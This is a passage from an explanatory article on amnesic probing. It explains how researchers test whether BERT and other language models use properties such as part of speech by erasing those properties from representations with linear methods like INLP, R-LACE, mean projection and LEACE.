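# Amnesic Probing: Testing Whether a Model Uses a Property by Removing It

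## Why decoding a property does not show that a model uses it

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network relies on a particular piece of information when it makes predictions. Researchers first check that they can read the information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, off the network's internal state. They then erase it from that state, let the network finish its computation, and measure how much its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020; journal version 2021) and tried it on the language model BERT. The method addresses a limitation of probing, an older and very popular technique, which can show that a network's internal state contains some piece of information but not that the network uses it.

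### Representations and probes

A language model assigns probabilities to words given the text around them. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to do this by filling in blanks. Its training procedure hid some of the words in a text and adjusted the network's weights, the constants in its arithmetic, until the network predicted the hidden words well. The network is a series of layers. Each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) for every word in the text and computes a new vector for every word, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The vector that a layer computes for a word is the word's representation at that layer. BERT-base, the version that Elazar and colleagues studied, has twelve layers, and its vectors are 768 numbers long. A last step turns the final representation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

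The 768 numbers have no assigned meanings, and a person can't interpret them by looking at them. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property of the word from its representation. They run sentences that people have already labelled for the property through the model without changing its weights, store the representations, and train the probe to match each one to its label. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give a simple case. For "The cat meows for dinner", a part-of-speech probe receives five representations and should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the property is decodable from the representation. Most probes are linear. For each possible label, a linear probe multiplies every number in the representation by a weight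 and adds up the products and a constant. It then picks the label with the largest total.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in fixed word vectors. Other groups soon extended it to translation systems, sentence encoders and image networks. Researchers took a good probe score as evidence of different things, from the quality of a representation to how the model performs its own task. The last interpretation is a problem because a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use.

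### What a high score leaves open

In Belinkov's notation, a model f learns from one dataset to predict an output y from an input x. A probe g later learns from another dataset to predict a property z from f_l(x), the representation of x at layer l. The probe's score measures a statistical dependence between the representation and the property, without taking the model's output y into account.

A toy case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. Suppose too that the rest of the model scores some candidate word by the sum

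s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

A probe with access to r₁ will name the part of speech without a single error, whatever the value of w₁. Yet if w₁ is 0, the score does not depend on r₁ at all, and a noun and a verb with the same r₂ get the same prediction. The probe's training involves r₁ and never involves w₁. In the terms that the rest of this account keeps to, part of speech is decodable here, and it is used only if w₁ differs from 0. (*Used* means that the model's own predictions depend on the property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) has the term "functional encodings" for encodings of this sort.)

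A probe may decode a property that a real network doesn't use, as in the toy model with w₁ = 0, for several reasons. The representation may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. And sometimes the probe learns the task itself. In a 2019 study that Belinkov reviews, Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels that they could learn only by memorising, and some probes, especially nonlinear ones, still scored well.

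Even when a model uses a property, a probe that decodes it well may have found a direction the model does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports such a case in a toy transformer, a small network of the same general type as BERT. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded the target variable, but intervening along their directions did not affect the network as changing a variable it uses should. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights, with the penalty's strength chosen by the results of interventions, largely passed the same test.

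Training can make a network use some of its capacity to encode a property that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tracking tense gave a model no benefit on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally many pairs of mixed tense, then probed both sets of models for tense. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy on the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent on the comparison model, where guessing gives 50 percent.

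Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the two scores dropped to about 63 and 64 percent, still above guessing and nearly the same for both models. In another experiment, models had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a c. These networks are older and much smaller than BERT, so we shouldn't expect the percentages to carry over. But one clear case is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode.

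### From reading a representation to editing it

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to change the representation and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues had already done this in *Under the Hood* (2018) with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. They studied subject-verb agreement, which becomes hard for a network when nouns of the other number stand between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict from the LSTM's state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. On test sentences, they paused the network just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, shifted the state slightly in the direction that brought the prediction closer to the correct number, and then let the network read on.

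After the edit, the LSTM preferred the correct verb form in 85.4 percent of sentences, up from 78.1 percent, and in 75.6 percent of grammatical nonsense sentences, up from 70.7 percent. Its word predictions in general hardly changed. Later computation evidently responded to the information the probes had found. But because the edit supplies the right answer, the result shows that the network can benefit from better information about number, and is weaker evidence of how much the network depended on that information before the edit.

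Removing information tests more directly whether a model depends on it. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) did this for text classifiers built on BERT. Their running example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. It might be reacting to an article's adjectives or to the politician discussed, and correlations cannot separate the two because they go together in real text. The ideal comparison would be the same article with only the politician changed, but generating such texts automatically is very hard, so Feder and colleagues changed the representation instead. They trained an additional copy of BERT with one objective that pushed it to forget the chosen concept and, where needed, others that made it keep correlated concepts. They then compared the classifier's performance with the original and altered representations.

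Elazar and colleagues, working at the same time, wanted to test the original network, and retraining produces a different one. They also cited earlier evidence that this kind of adversarial training leaves some of the information in place. Their method keeps the weights fixed and edits only the vectors that pass through the network, using a linear removal algorithm that Ravfogel and others had published shortly before. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing with making the distinction between encoded and used information explicit.

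The set-up is short. Let x be an input, for instance a word in its sentence, and let ŷ be the model's prediction for it. Split the model into an encoder h, which turns x into a representation, and a later part c, which turns the representation into the prediction:

ŷ = c(h(x)).

Each input also has a value z of the property Z, such as its part of speech. The representation after an edit that removes Z is h(x)^¬Z, where ¬ means "not". Amnesic probing measures the difference between c(h(x)) and c(h(x)^¬Z). Since c is the same in both, any difference must come from the edit.

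Where the model is split into h and c determines which part of it the test covers. If h covers all twelve of BERT's layers, c is only the last step from vector to word probabilities, and the test shows only whether that step uses the property. The layers in h could have used a property that remains in the vector but that c doesn't use. If the split comes earlier, the test also covers the layers after it.

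### The inference and its weak points

The method's reasoning is like that of any ablation experiment, which disables a component and looks for the effect. If a model uses a property Z for a task, removing Z should make it worse at the task. Conversely, Elazar and colleagues argue, if removing Z has little or no influence, Z is not a significant factor in how the model solves the task.

In the toy case, removing the property means setting r₁ to 0, which changes the score by w₁r₁. Since r₁ is always +1 or −1, the score stays the same exactly when w₁ is 0. The edit therefore shows whether the model uses r₁, which the probe could not detect.

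If removing a property hurts every model that uses it, then a model unhurt by the removal does not use the property. It does not follow that a model uses a property whenever removal hurts, which is the conclusion researchers most often want to draw. To draw it, they must also assume that the edit harmed nothing else useful to the model. Ravichander and colleagues had already noticed this asymmetry. They wrote that a property is not needed for a task if a model keeps its accuracy when the property is suppressed, but that a loss of accuracy does not prove the property is important.

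A removal can fail that premise by deleting other information along with the target property. Suppose the edit to the toy representation sets r₂ to 0 along with r₁. The score now shifts by w₂r₂ even if the model ignores part of speech, and the researcher wrongly attributes the drop to the loss of part-of-speech information. This is a practical worry because an edit to a vector of 768 numbers may remove hundreds of directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, stress that a drop on its own does not show that the target information helped. The problem is worst when the other lost information correlates with the target property, as a word's position in the sentence does with its grammatical function.

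The opposite failure is an incomplete removal. The edit may delete the part of Z that a linear probe can find but miss a part stored in another form that later layers can still read. Predictions then stay the same even though the model uses Z. Barez and colleagues make the related point that unchanged behaviour does not prove non-use, because the network may hold redundant copies of the information or reach the same output by another route. Concluding that a model does not use Z therefore also requires assuming that the removal left it no other access to Z.

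Elazar and colleagues name two aims of a good removal, completeness (erasing all of the property Z) and selectivity (leaving everything else alone). Davies and Khakzar describe a tension between them, since a more powerful edit is likely to erase more of Z but also to do more damage elsewhere.

Probing is still useful. A model cannot use information that its representation lacks, so Elazar and colleagues require a successful probe before they apply their test. The edit also needs a decodable property to remove. A low probe score does not prove that the information is absent, however, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

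### The procedure in brief

To test whether BERT uses part of speech, a researcher collects sentences with a part-of-speech label on every word, runs them through BERT, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the representations. If the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, the test stops there. Otherwise, the researcher computes an edit that removes part of speech and confirms that newly trained probes now fail. The researcher then passes the edited vector for a word such as "ran" through the rest of BERT and records how often BERT still predicts the right word and how far its probabilities have shifted. There are two controls. One removes the same number of random directions instead, and the other gives the true labels back to see whether performance returns.

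## Choosing the property, the behaviour and the place to intervene

The result of an amnesic probing experiment depends on choices the researcher makes before removing anything: which labels define the property, what behaviour to measure and how to score it, whether the input includes the word the model has to predict, and which vectors to edit. A poor choice can hide a real dependence or make a model seem to depend on a property it doesn't use.

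### The property and its labels

A probe learns a property from labelled examples, so in practice the property is whatever the labels distinguish. Elazar and colleagues tried six sets of labels on BERT. Three came from an English treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences: 12 coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb; 45 fine ones, which also separate singular from plural nouns; and 41 dependency labels for a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The other three came from OntoNotes, a corpus with several kinds of annotation: 19 labels for named entities, such as people and places; a yes-or-no label for whether a word begins a phrase; and another for whether it ends one.

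| Property | Labels | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Linear probe (%) | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 41 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 |
| Named entity | 19 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 |

The probe scores are for BERT's final layer with the word visible. The last column shows how many directions Elazar and colleagues deleted before a new probe came within one point of guessing.

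The number of labels matters because iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the removal algorithm in Amnesic Probing, trains a probe, deletes one direction per label, and repeats until a new probe fails. Dependency labels and phrase starts both took 18 rounds, but INLP deleted 738 directions for the 41 dependency labels and only 36 for the two phrase-start labels. Directions can overlap, so the vectors lose somewhat fewer dimensions than that. After 738 deletions, a vector of 768 numbers holds little information of any kind, so a drop in performance is weak evidence about dependency labels in particular. Newer methods delete about one direction per label in total, which makes them much safer for testing large label sets.

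Fine labels are closer to the distinctions a model may use, but some nearly identify the word. The standard English set of 45 tags has a tag used only for "to". Erasing fine part of speech therefore also removes some information about which word it is, and the model needs that information whether or not it uses part of speech. Coarse labels mostly avoid this, but a null result with them doesn't rule out that the model uses a finer distinction such as tense.

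How often each label occurs affects how to interpret a probe's accuracy. The named-entity probe gets 93.53 percent, slightly more than the probe for coarse part of speech. But most words aren't part of a name, so always guessing the most common label already gets 86.09 percent. The named-entity probe improves on that baseline by about seven points, while the part-of-speech probe improves on its own by about sixty. Rare labels also limit how much removing a property can change average accuracy. If a model used entity information only to predict names, removing it could lower accuracy over all words by at most about 14 points, because only about 14 percent of words belong to names.

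Hand-made labels are accurate but scarce, and the alternative is to label text automatically. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the removal method of that name, did this for the LLaMA and Pythia language models. The corpora these models learned from have no part-of-speech labels, so the paper used a program from the spaCy library to tag samples of about 4.2 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Automatic labelling gives far more data, from the kind of text the model was trained to predict, but the removal then targets the program's labels, including its errors.

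The researcher also decides which words to take the labels from. Both nouns and verbs have grammatical number, and *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* fitted separate removals for nouns, visible verbs, hidden verbs and a mixture. A removal fitted on verbs had almost no effect when the researchers applied it to nouns. If they had fitted only that one, they might have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use number on nouns.

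An experiment can remove one distinction, such as determiners against all other words, instead of the whole label set. Elazar and colleagues did this for 11 of the coarse labels, with 60 rounds of INLP each. With the word hidden, removing the determiner distinction lowered BERT's accuracy from 56.98 to 51.04 percent, and removing the noun distinction lowered it to 55.79. Random deletions left it between 56.05 and 56.49, so the noun result is barely distinguishable from random damage. Removing all the coarse labels at once lowered accuracy to 33.28 percent, but that result doesn't show which distinctions matter. Using the same number of rounds for each label also makes the labels easier to compare. Elazar and colleagues don't rank whole properties against each other, because some removals took out far more of the vector than others.

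### The behaviour to test

Elazar and colleagues measured how well BERT predicts words in ordinary text. This task needs no special dataset, is close to what BERT learned to do in training, and can reveal uses of a property that nobody anticipated. But nobody knows how much worse the predictions should get when a model that relies on part of speech loses that information. Topic or a fixed phrase is enough to predict many words, so a small drop in performance may mean that the model hardly uses the property, or that few words in the sample require it.

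*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* has a stricter criterion. The researcher should choose a task that a model can solve only with information about the property, and the model should already do well on it. The paper's example is subject-verb agreement. The model receives a sentence with the verb hidden:

The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies.

The model succeeds if p(goes) > p(go), where p is the probability it gives each word in this context. The subject, "boy", is singular, but the plural distractor "keys" is closer to the verb, so a model that went by the nearest noun would choose "go".

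In subject-verb agreement, only the subject's number determines the correct verb form, so a model that reliably chooses the right verb must use number somewhere. Removal therefore tests whether the model uses the particular encoding that the probe found, whereas in general word prediction it tests whether the model uses the property at all. If removing the encoding has no effect, the researcher has removed the wrong encoding or edited the wrong place, and cannot conclude that the model ignores number.

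The argument requires that the model can't get the answer from words other than the subject noun. A determiner such as "these" also reveals number, for example. To check this, the researchers blocked the other words from reading the subject's vector across a range of layers. Agreement accuracy fell by up to about 40 percent, which they took as evidence that the noun itself is the main source. Both verb forms must also be in the model's vocabulary, and the model must be more accurate than a rule that always chooses the more common number.

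Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that agreement also includes a property that should not affect the verb. The verb agrees in number with its subject and not with another noun such as "keys", so researchers can test whether an edit aimed at one noun's number also disturbs the other's.

The criterion suits number well, but it is hard to devise a task that a model could solve only by using part of speech. An agreement result also doesn't show how much number matters for predicting words in general. Some experiments test a practical task as a middle course. For instance, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports how removing grammatical relations affects translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning.

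### Scoring the change

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's most probable word is the correct one. It is easy to interpret and shows whether the removal helped or hurt. But it changes only when a different word becomes the most probable. Suppose a model completes "She closed the ___" with "door" at probability 0.7, "window" at 0.2 and "book" at 0.1, and "door" is correct. If a removal changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model is less confident in "door", but its accuracy is the same.

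This problem is worst for tasks the model does very well, which the criterion above favours. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT scored 96.3 percent on a negation task before a removal and showed no detectable drop afterwards. The removal may have weakened the model's preference for the right answers without changing its answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to a related technique that swaps internal vectors between inputs, recommends continuous measures over accuracy.

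One continuous measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Elazar and colleagues report next to accuracy. It compares the model's whole distribution over words before the removal, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)),

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. For the example,

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097.

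The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed and positive otherwise, whether the change was good or bad. If the removal had raised "door" to 0.9 and left 0.05 for each of the others, the prediction would have improved, but the divergence would be 0.171, larger than for the harmful edit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contrasts this with the difference between two answers' scores, which can rise or fall.

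KL divergence can also miss large changes to improbable words. If a removal doubles a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and scales the rest down to match, the divergence is about 0.00003. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves in general that two distributions can have a tiny divergence even when the ratio between their probabilities for some outcome is large.

For a task like agreement, the natural measure compares the model's probabilities for a minimal pair, two candidates that differ only in the property, such as "goes" and "go". The researcher can count how often the model gives the correct verb the higher probability, or record the logarithm of p(goes)/p(go), which also shows how strongly the model favours one verb. This logarithm equals the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

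The measure leaves out all other words. If p(goes) and p(go) are 0.4 and 0.1 before a removal and 0.004 and 0.001 after it, the log ratio is 1.39 both times, although the model now puts almost all its probability on other words. A single pair of verbs may also be too narrow a test. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) edits representations to shift this log ratio directly, and extends it to sets of verbs, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was".

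The choice of continuous measure can change the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the token positions at which GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the subject stood out much more when measured by probability than by logit difference, with ratios of 4.33 and 1.22 respectively in one version of the experiment.

Cross-entropy suits long stretches of ordinary text. At each position, it is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives a four-letter word probability 1/8, its loss is 3 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte, since each English letter is one byte. If removing the property lowers the probability to 1/64, the loss doubles to 1.5 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

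In *LEACE*, removing part of speech at every layer raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.90 on the same text. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use those frequencies, so a loss above 2.90 would suggest wider damage. Cross-entropy doesn't show what the model predicted instead of the correct word, and an average over a corpus can hide severe damage to one kind of word.

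### Whether the model sees the word

The word BERT has to predict can be visible in the input sentence (the non-masked setting) or hidden (the masked setting). At the final layer, BERT predicts the correct word in 94.12 percent of cases in the non-masked setting and 56.98 percent in the masked setting.

When the word is visible, the task is close to copying, because the vector already contains information about the word's identity. Removing part of speech then tests whether the model needs that property to reproduce a word it has read. When the word is hidden, the model has to infer it from the context, and removing part of speech tests whether an inferred part of speech helps to narrow down the candidates.

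The masked setting is closer to BERT's training, so it is better for learning how BERT predicts words. The non-masked setting is useful for following up on probing studies, which mostly use representations of visible words. Probing is also easier when the word is visible, since a word often reveals its own part of speech. The probe for coarse part of speech scores 92.34 percent with the word visible and 84.40 percent with it hidden. Masking also takes more computation, because the model needs a separate run for every word.

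A finding made with the word visible to the model may not hold when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues found that removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 when the word was visible, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was hidden. They warn against comparing the sizes of the effects between the two settings, because the removals deleted different numbers of directions.

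This choice doesn't exist for models that write text from left to right, such as LLaMA. They predict each token from the ones before it, so the correct token is always hidden. The part-of-speech label belongs to a token the model has already read, and removing part-of-speech information tests whether the grammatical class of earlier words helps to predict later ones.

### The layer and the token

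An edit tests only the computation that follows it, so a null result at the last layer does not show whether the model used the property earlier. When removing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer did no harm, Elazar and colleagues suggested that the model might process them earlier, and they did find some effect in the middle layers when the word was hidden. Editing an earlier layer tests more of the model, but later layers may rebuild the property from what remains, which cannot happen after an edit to the last layer.

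Most researchers therefore repeat the experiment at each layer. Another option is to edit all the layers in a single run, so that a property that reappears at one layer is removed again at the next. *LEACE* introduced this as concept scrubbing. The edits cannot all be fitted to the unedited model, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. The algorithm instead fits and applies the edit at the first layer, then runs the edited vectors through to the second layer before fitting the edit there, and so on. INLP is unsuitable for this because deleting dozens or hundreds of directions at every layer would reduce the model's output to gibberish.

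The earliest layers may contain nothing to remove for hidden words. Every blank starts with the same vector, so a probe cannot predict from it whether the missing verb is singular or plural. In the agreement study, number became decodable at the blank over roughly the first seven layers.

Each layer has one vector per token, and the researcher must choose which to edit. In the agreement sentence, the model has to carry the number of "boy" to the blank. The study found that removing number from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8, while removing it from the blank hurt performance only from layer 9 on. Testing the subject at layer 10 alone would have wrongly suggested that BERT does not use the subject's number. Barez and colleagues note that the choice of component also matters, because a layer computes several intermediate vectors. The experiments on LLaMA and Pythia edited the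 input to each layer just after a step that rescales it.

BERT also adds special tokens to its input, such as markers for the start and end of a text. These tokens have no part of speech, and Elazar and colleagues neither used them to fit the removal nor edited them. This avoids applying the edit to vectors unlike those it was fitted on, but later layers can still use any information about the sentence that the special tokens' vectors contain.

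### Separate data, repeated runs and fixed criteria

A removal fitted and tested on the same text may rely on accidents of that text, so the two steps need separate data. Canby and colleagues used 40 percent of their sentences for the edits, 40 percent to train independent probes that checked the edits, and 20 percent for the final test. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, gives a rule for when a property counts as used. The property must be decodable on validation data. On test data, the drop after removal must be reliably above zero, remain significant after correction for the number of properties tested, and exceed the drop from a random removal.

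Random variation between runs can be large, especially with INLP, which trains a new set of probes in every round. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated Elazar and colleagues' experiment on fine part of speech, INLP deleted 765 directions instead of 585. BERT's accuracy was 14.6 percent after this removal and 4.86 percent after deleting the same number of random directions. In the original experiment, accuracy was 12.31 percent after the real removal and 56.47 percent after the random deletions, so the conclusion reversed. Reporting several runs with their spread would expose such instability, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run because of limited computing power.

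Six properties, twelve layers, two settings and two measures make 288 results, and some will look striking by chance. One protection is to fix the analysis in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors that language models make in mathematics, recorded the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before computing any result on the held-out data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis with a category such as pre-registered, exploratory or pilot. One of its pre-registered tests found a gain of 6.4 points, below the pass mark of 8.25, and the paper records the outcome as unclear.

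## Linear methods for removing a property

After choosing the property, behaviour and layer, the researcher computes the edit. Amnesic probing experiments nearly always use a linear edit, which multiplies every representation by the same matrix and sometimes adds a constant vector. The researcher fits the matrix on labelled representations and can then apply it to any other representation, labelled or not. A linear edit can prevent every linear probe from recovering the property, but a nonlinear probe may still recover it.

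The common linear edits are projections. A projection moves each point along one or more chosen directions onto a flat surface with fewer dimensions, and repeating it changes nothing. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place on the surface, while an oblique one moves it to the surface at a slant. Deleting a direction means projecting along it, so points that differed only in that direction end up in the same place.

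### An example in two dimensions

Take a set of words, half nouns and half verbs, whose representations consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The nouns average (1, 0) and the verbs average (−1, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so a word with a high x₂ tends to have a high x₁ as well. Over all the words together, the gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of x₁. The covariance matrices are therefore

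within each class: [[1, 1], [1, 2]]
over all words: [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Assume also that each class forms a normal (bell-shaped) cloud, so that we can calculate how accurate a probe would be.

The two classes differ only in their average x₁. A probe that uses x₁ alone classifies 84 percent of words correctly, but the best linear probe, which uses 2x₁ − x₂, reaches 92 percent. Although x₂ alone carries no information about the class, it varies with x₁ within each class, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the within-class variation in x₁. The weights of the best probe therefore point along (2, −1), even though the classes differ along (1, 0).

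### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, which has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix A with one row per label, or a single row if the property has two values, and it scores a representation x by computing Ax.
2. Find the nullspace of A, which is the set of all vectors x for which Ax = 0, and project every representation orthogonally onto it. If A is a single row a, the projection takes x to x − (a·x / a·a) a.
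3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project them onto its nullspace as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

Step 2 makes the first classifier useless, because the classifier now gives every word the same scores. The orthogonal projection does this with the smallest possible change, moving each point to the closest point in the nullspace. A different classifier could still succeed, so steps 3 and 4 are needed. Each new classifier uses directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the projections combine into a single matrix, and the final edit is one multiplication regardless of the number of rounds.

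In the example, the first classifier has weights (2, −1). Projecting along that direction sends (x₁, x₂) to

((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, 2(x₁ + 2x₂)/5).

The nouns now average (0.2, 0.4) and the verbs (−0.2, −0.4). The classes are closer together, but a new probe still classifies 61 percent of the words correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so INLP runs a second round. The first projection left all the points on one line, so the second sends every word to (0, 0). This removes part of speech, but it also removes x₂, which never contained any information about part of speech.

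Something similar seems to happen in real representations. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. They took 7,500 words with male associations, 7,500 with female associations and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male words from the female ones without error. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender in these vectors. The earlier example suggests another explanation. Its classes differ in only one direction, but INLP takes two rounds because the classifier's weights point in a different direction.

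### Searching for the best direction: R-LACE

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) tested how many directions need to be removed. They first proved that INLP does not in general find the smallest set. Their proof concerns linear regression, where the direction to delete is the covariance between the representation and the label. INLP instead deletes the weights of the best regression. In the example, these directions are (1, 0) and (2, −1), respectively.

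For classification, they proposed R-LACE. The researcher chooses a number k, and the method looks for the orthogonal projection that removes k directions and maximizes the loss of the best linear classifier. It alternates between improving the classifier with the projection fixed and changing the projection to increase the loss with the classifier fixed. Projections are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE searches a larger set of matrices that includes all such averages.

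On the GloVe vectors, deleting a single direction with R-LACE reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50 percent. INLP had not reduced it to chance after deleting 20 directions. So one direction was enough to remove nearly all that linear classifiers could learn about gender, and INLP deleted many more because of how it picks directions. In the example, the only single direction that works is (1, 0), so a successful R-LACE search would map (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂).

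R-LACE still depends on a numerical search that may not find the best solution, and the researcher has to try several values of k.

### Using the class means: mean projection and SAL

Mean projection, proposed by Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, finds the same direction with a much simpler calculation. For a property with two values, it subtracts one class's mean representation from the other's and deletes the resulting direction, which makes the two class means equal. In the example the difference is (2, 0), so mean projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). The mean squared change, the average squared distance between a point and its edited version, is the average of x₁², or 2.

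Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explain why the classifiers in INLP give poor directions. The original INLP used support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap. Only points near the edges of the classes affect the boundary, whereas every point affects a class mean. A support vector machine may therefore give the same direction for two datasets that have the same edges but very different distributions inside them.

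For more than two labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues computed one direction per label, the class mean minus the mean of all other words. The deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so k labels give at most k − 1 independent directions. With 12 parts of speech, mean projection removes at most 11 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The directions are generally not at right angles, so the researcher has to remove the whole space they span at once. Projecting out one direction at a time can bring back some of what an earlier step removed.

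*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which calculates the covariance between every number in the representation and every label. SAL then uses singular value decomposition to break this covariance matrix into directions ordered by strength, and deletes the directions that covary most with the labels. The researcher chooses how many directions to delete, for instance by stopping where the strength drops sharply. For a two-valued property, SAL and mean projection are mathematically the same.

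In practice, Shao and colleagues had to delete two directions to remove gender from the GloVe vectors. Deleting one left a linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, but deleting two reduced it to 50.2 percent. The likely reason is that their formula averages the products of representations and labels without first subtracting the means, so the strongest direction mostly reflects what all the vectors have in common and the second reflects gender. It is therefore safer to centre the data before using a covariance method.

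### The linear guardedness theorem

Haghighatkhah and colleagues chose the class mean because it is one of the most characteristic values of a distribution, though they considered it a practical choice that could fail in theory. The following year, *LEACE* proved that linear probes fail if and only if the class means are equal.

The theorem uses the idea of a loss, a penalty for a prediction that grows as the prediction gets worse. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, squared error and the loss that trains support vector machines are all convex. Let X be the representation and let Z be the label, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the correct label. The following three statements are equivalent:

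- X is linearly guarded: for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
- Every class has the same mean representation, E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i.
- Every number in X has zero covariance with every entry of Z.

To prove that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor b + AX. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For example, suppose a probe with logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), gives two nouns the scores s = 1 and s = −1. The losses are 0.31 and 1.31, with an average of 0.81, but a score of 0 for both would cost only 0.69. Applied to all the words in class i, the inequality gives

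E[loss(b + AX, i) | Z = i] ≥ loss(b + A·E[X | Z = i], i).

If the class means are equal, E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i, and the right-hand side becomes loss(b + A·E[X], i). The prediction b + A·E[X] is the same for every word. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant prediction, and therefore no better than the best constant.

The proof in the other direction uses cross-entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of words with label i. The best constant prediction gives each label the probability pᵢ. If no linear predictor does better, a small change to the weights in A cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to those weights must be zero. For label i the slope is

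pᵢ(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]),

which is zero only if the mean of class i equals the overall mean. The third statement follows because the covariance between X and the i-th entry of Z is the same expression with the sign reversed.

The theorem also shows which linear edits work. Multiplying X by a matrix P changes its covariance with the labels Z from Σ_XZ to P·Σ_XZ, so the edited representation is linearly guarded exactly when P·Σ_XZ = 0. In the example, Σ_XZ points along (1, 0), so any successful edit must delete that direction. INLP's first round fails because it deletes (2, −1) instead. EleutherAI, where some of the developers of LEACE work, states in a blog post that for two classes, deleting the difference between the class means is necessary and sufficient.

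Mean projection therefore comes with a guarantee, as does SAL if the researcher deletes every direction that covaries with the labels. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. On new text, the class means will differ slightly, though the difference shrinks as the fitting sample grows.

### What the guarantee leaves out

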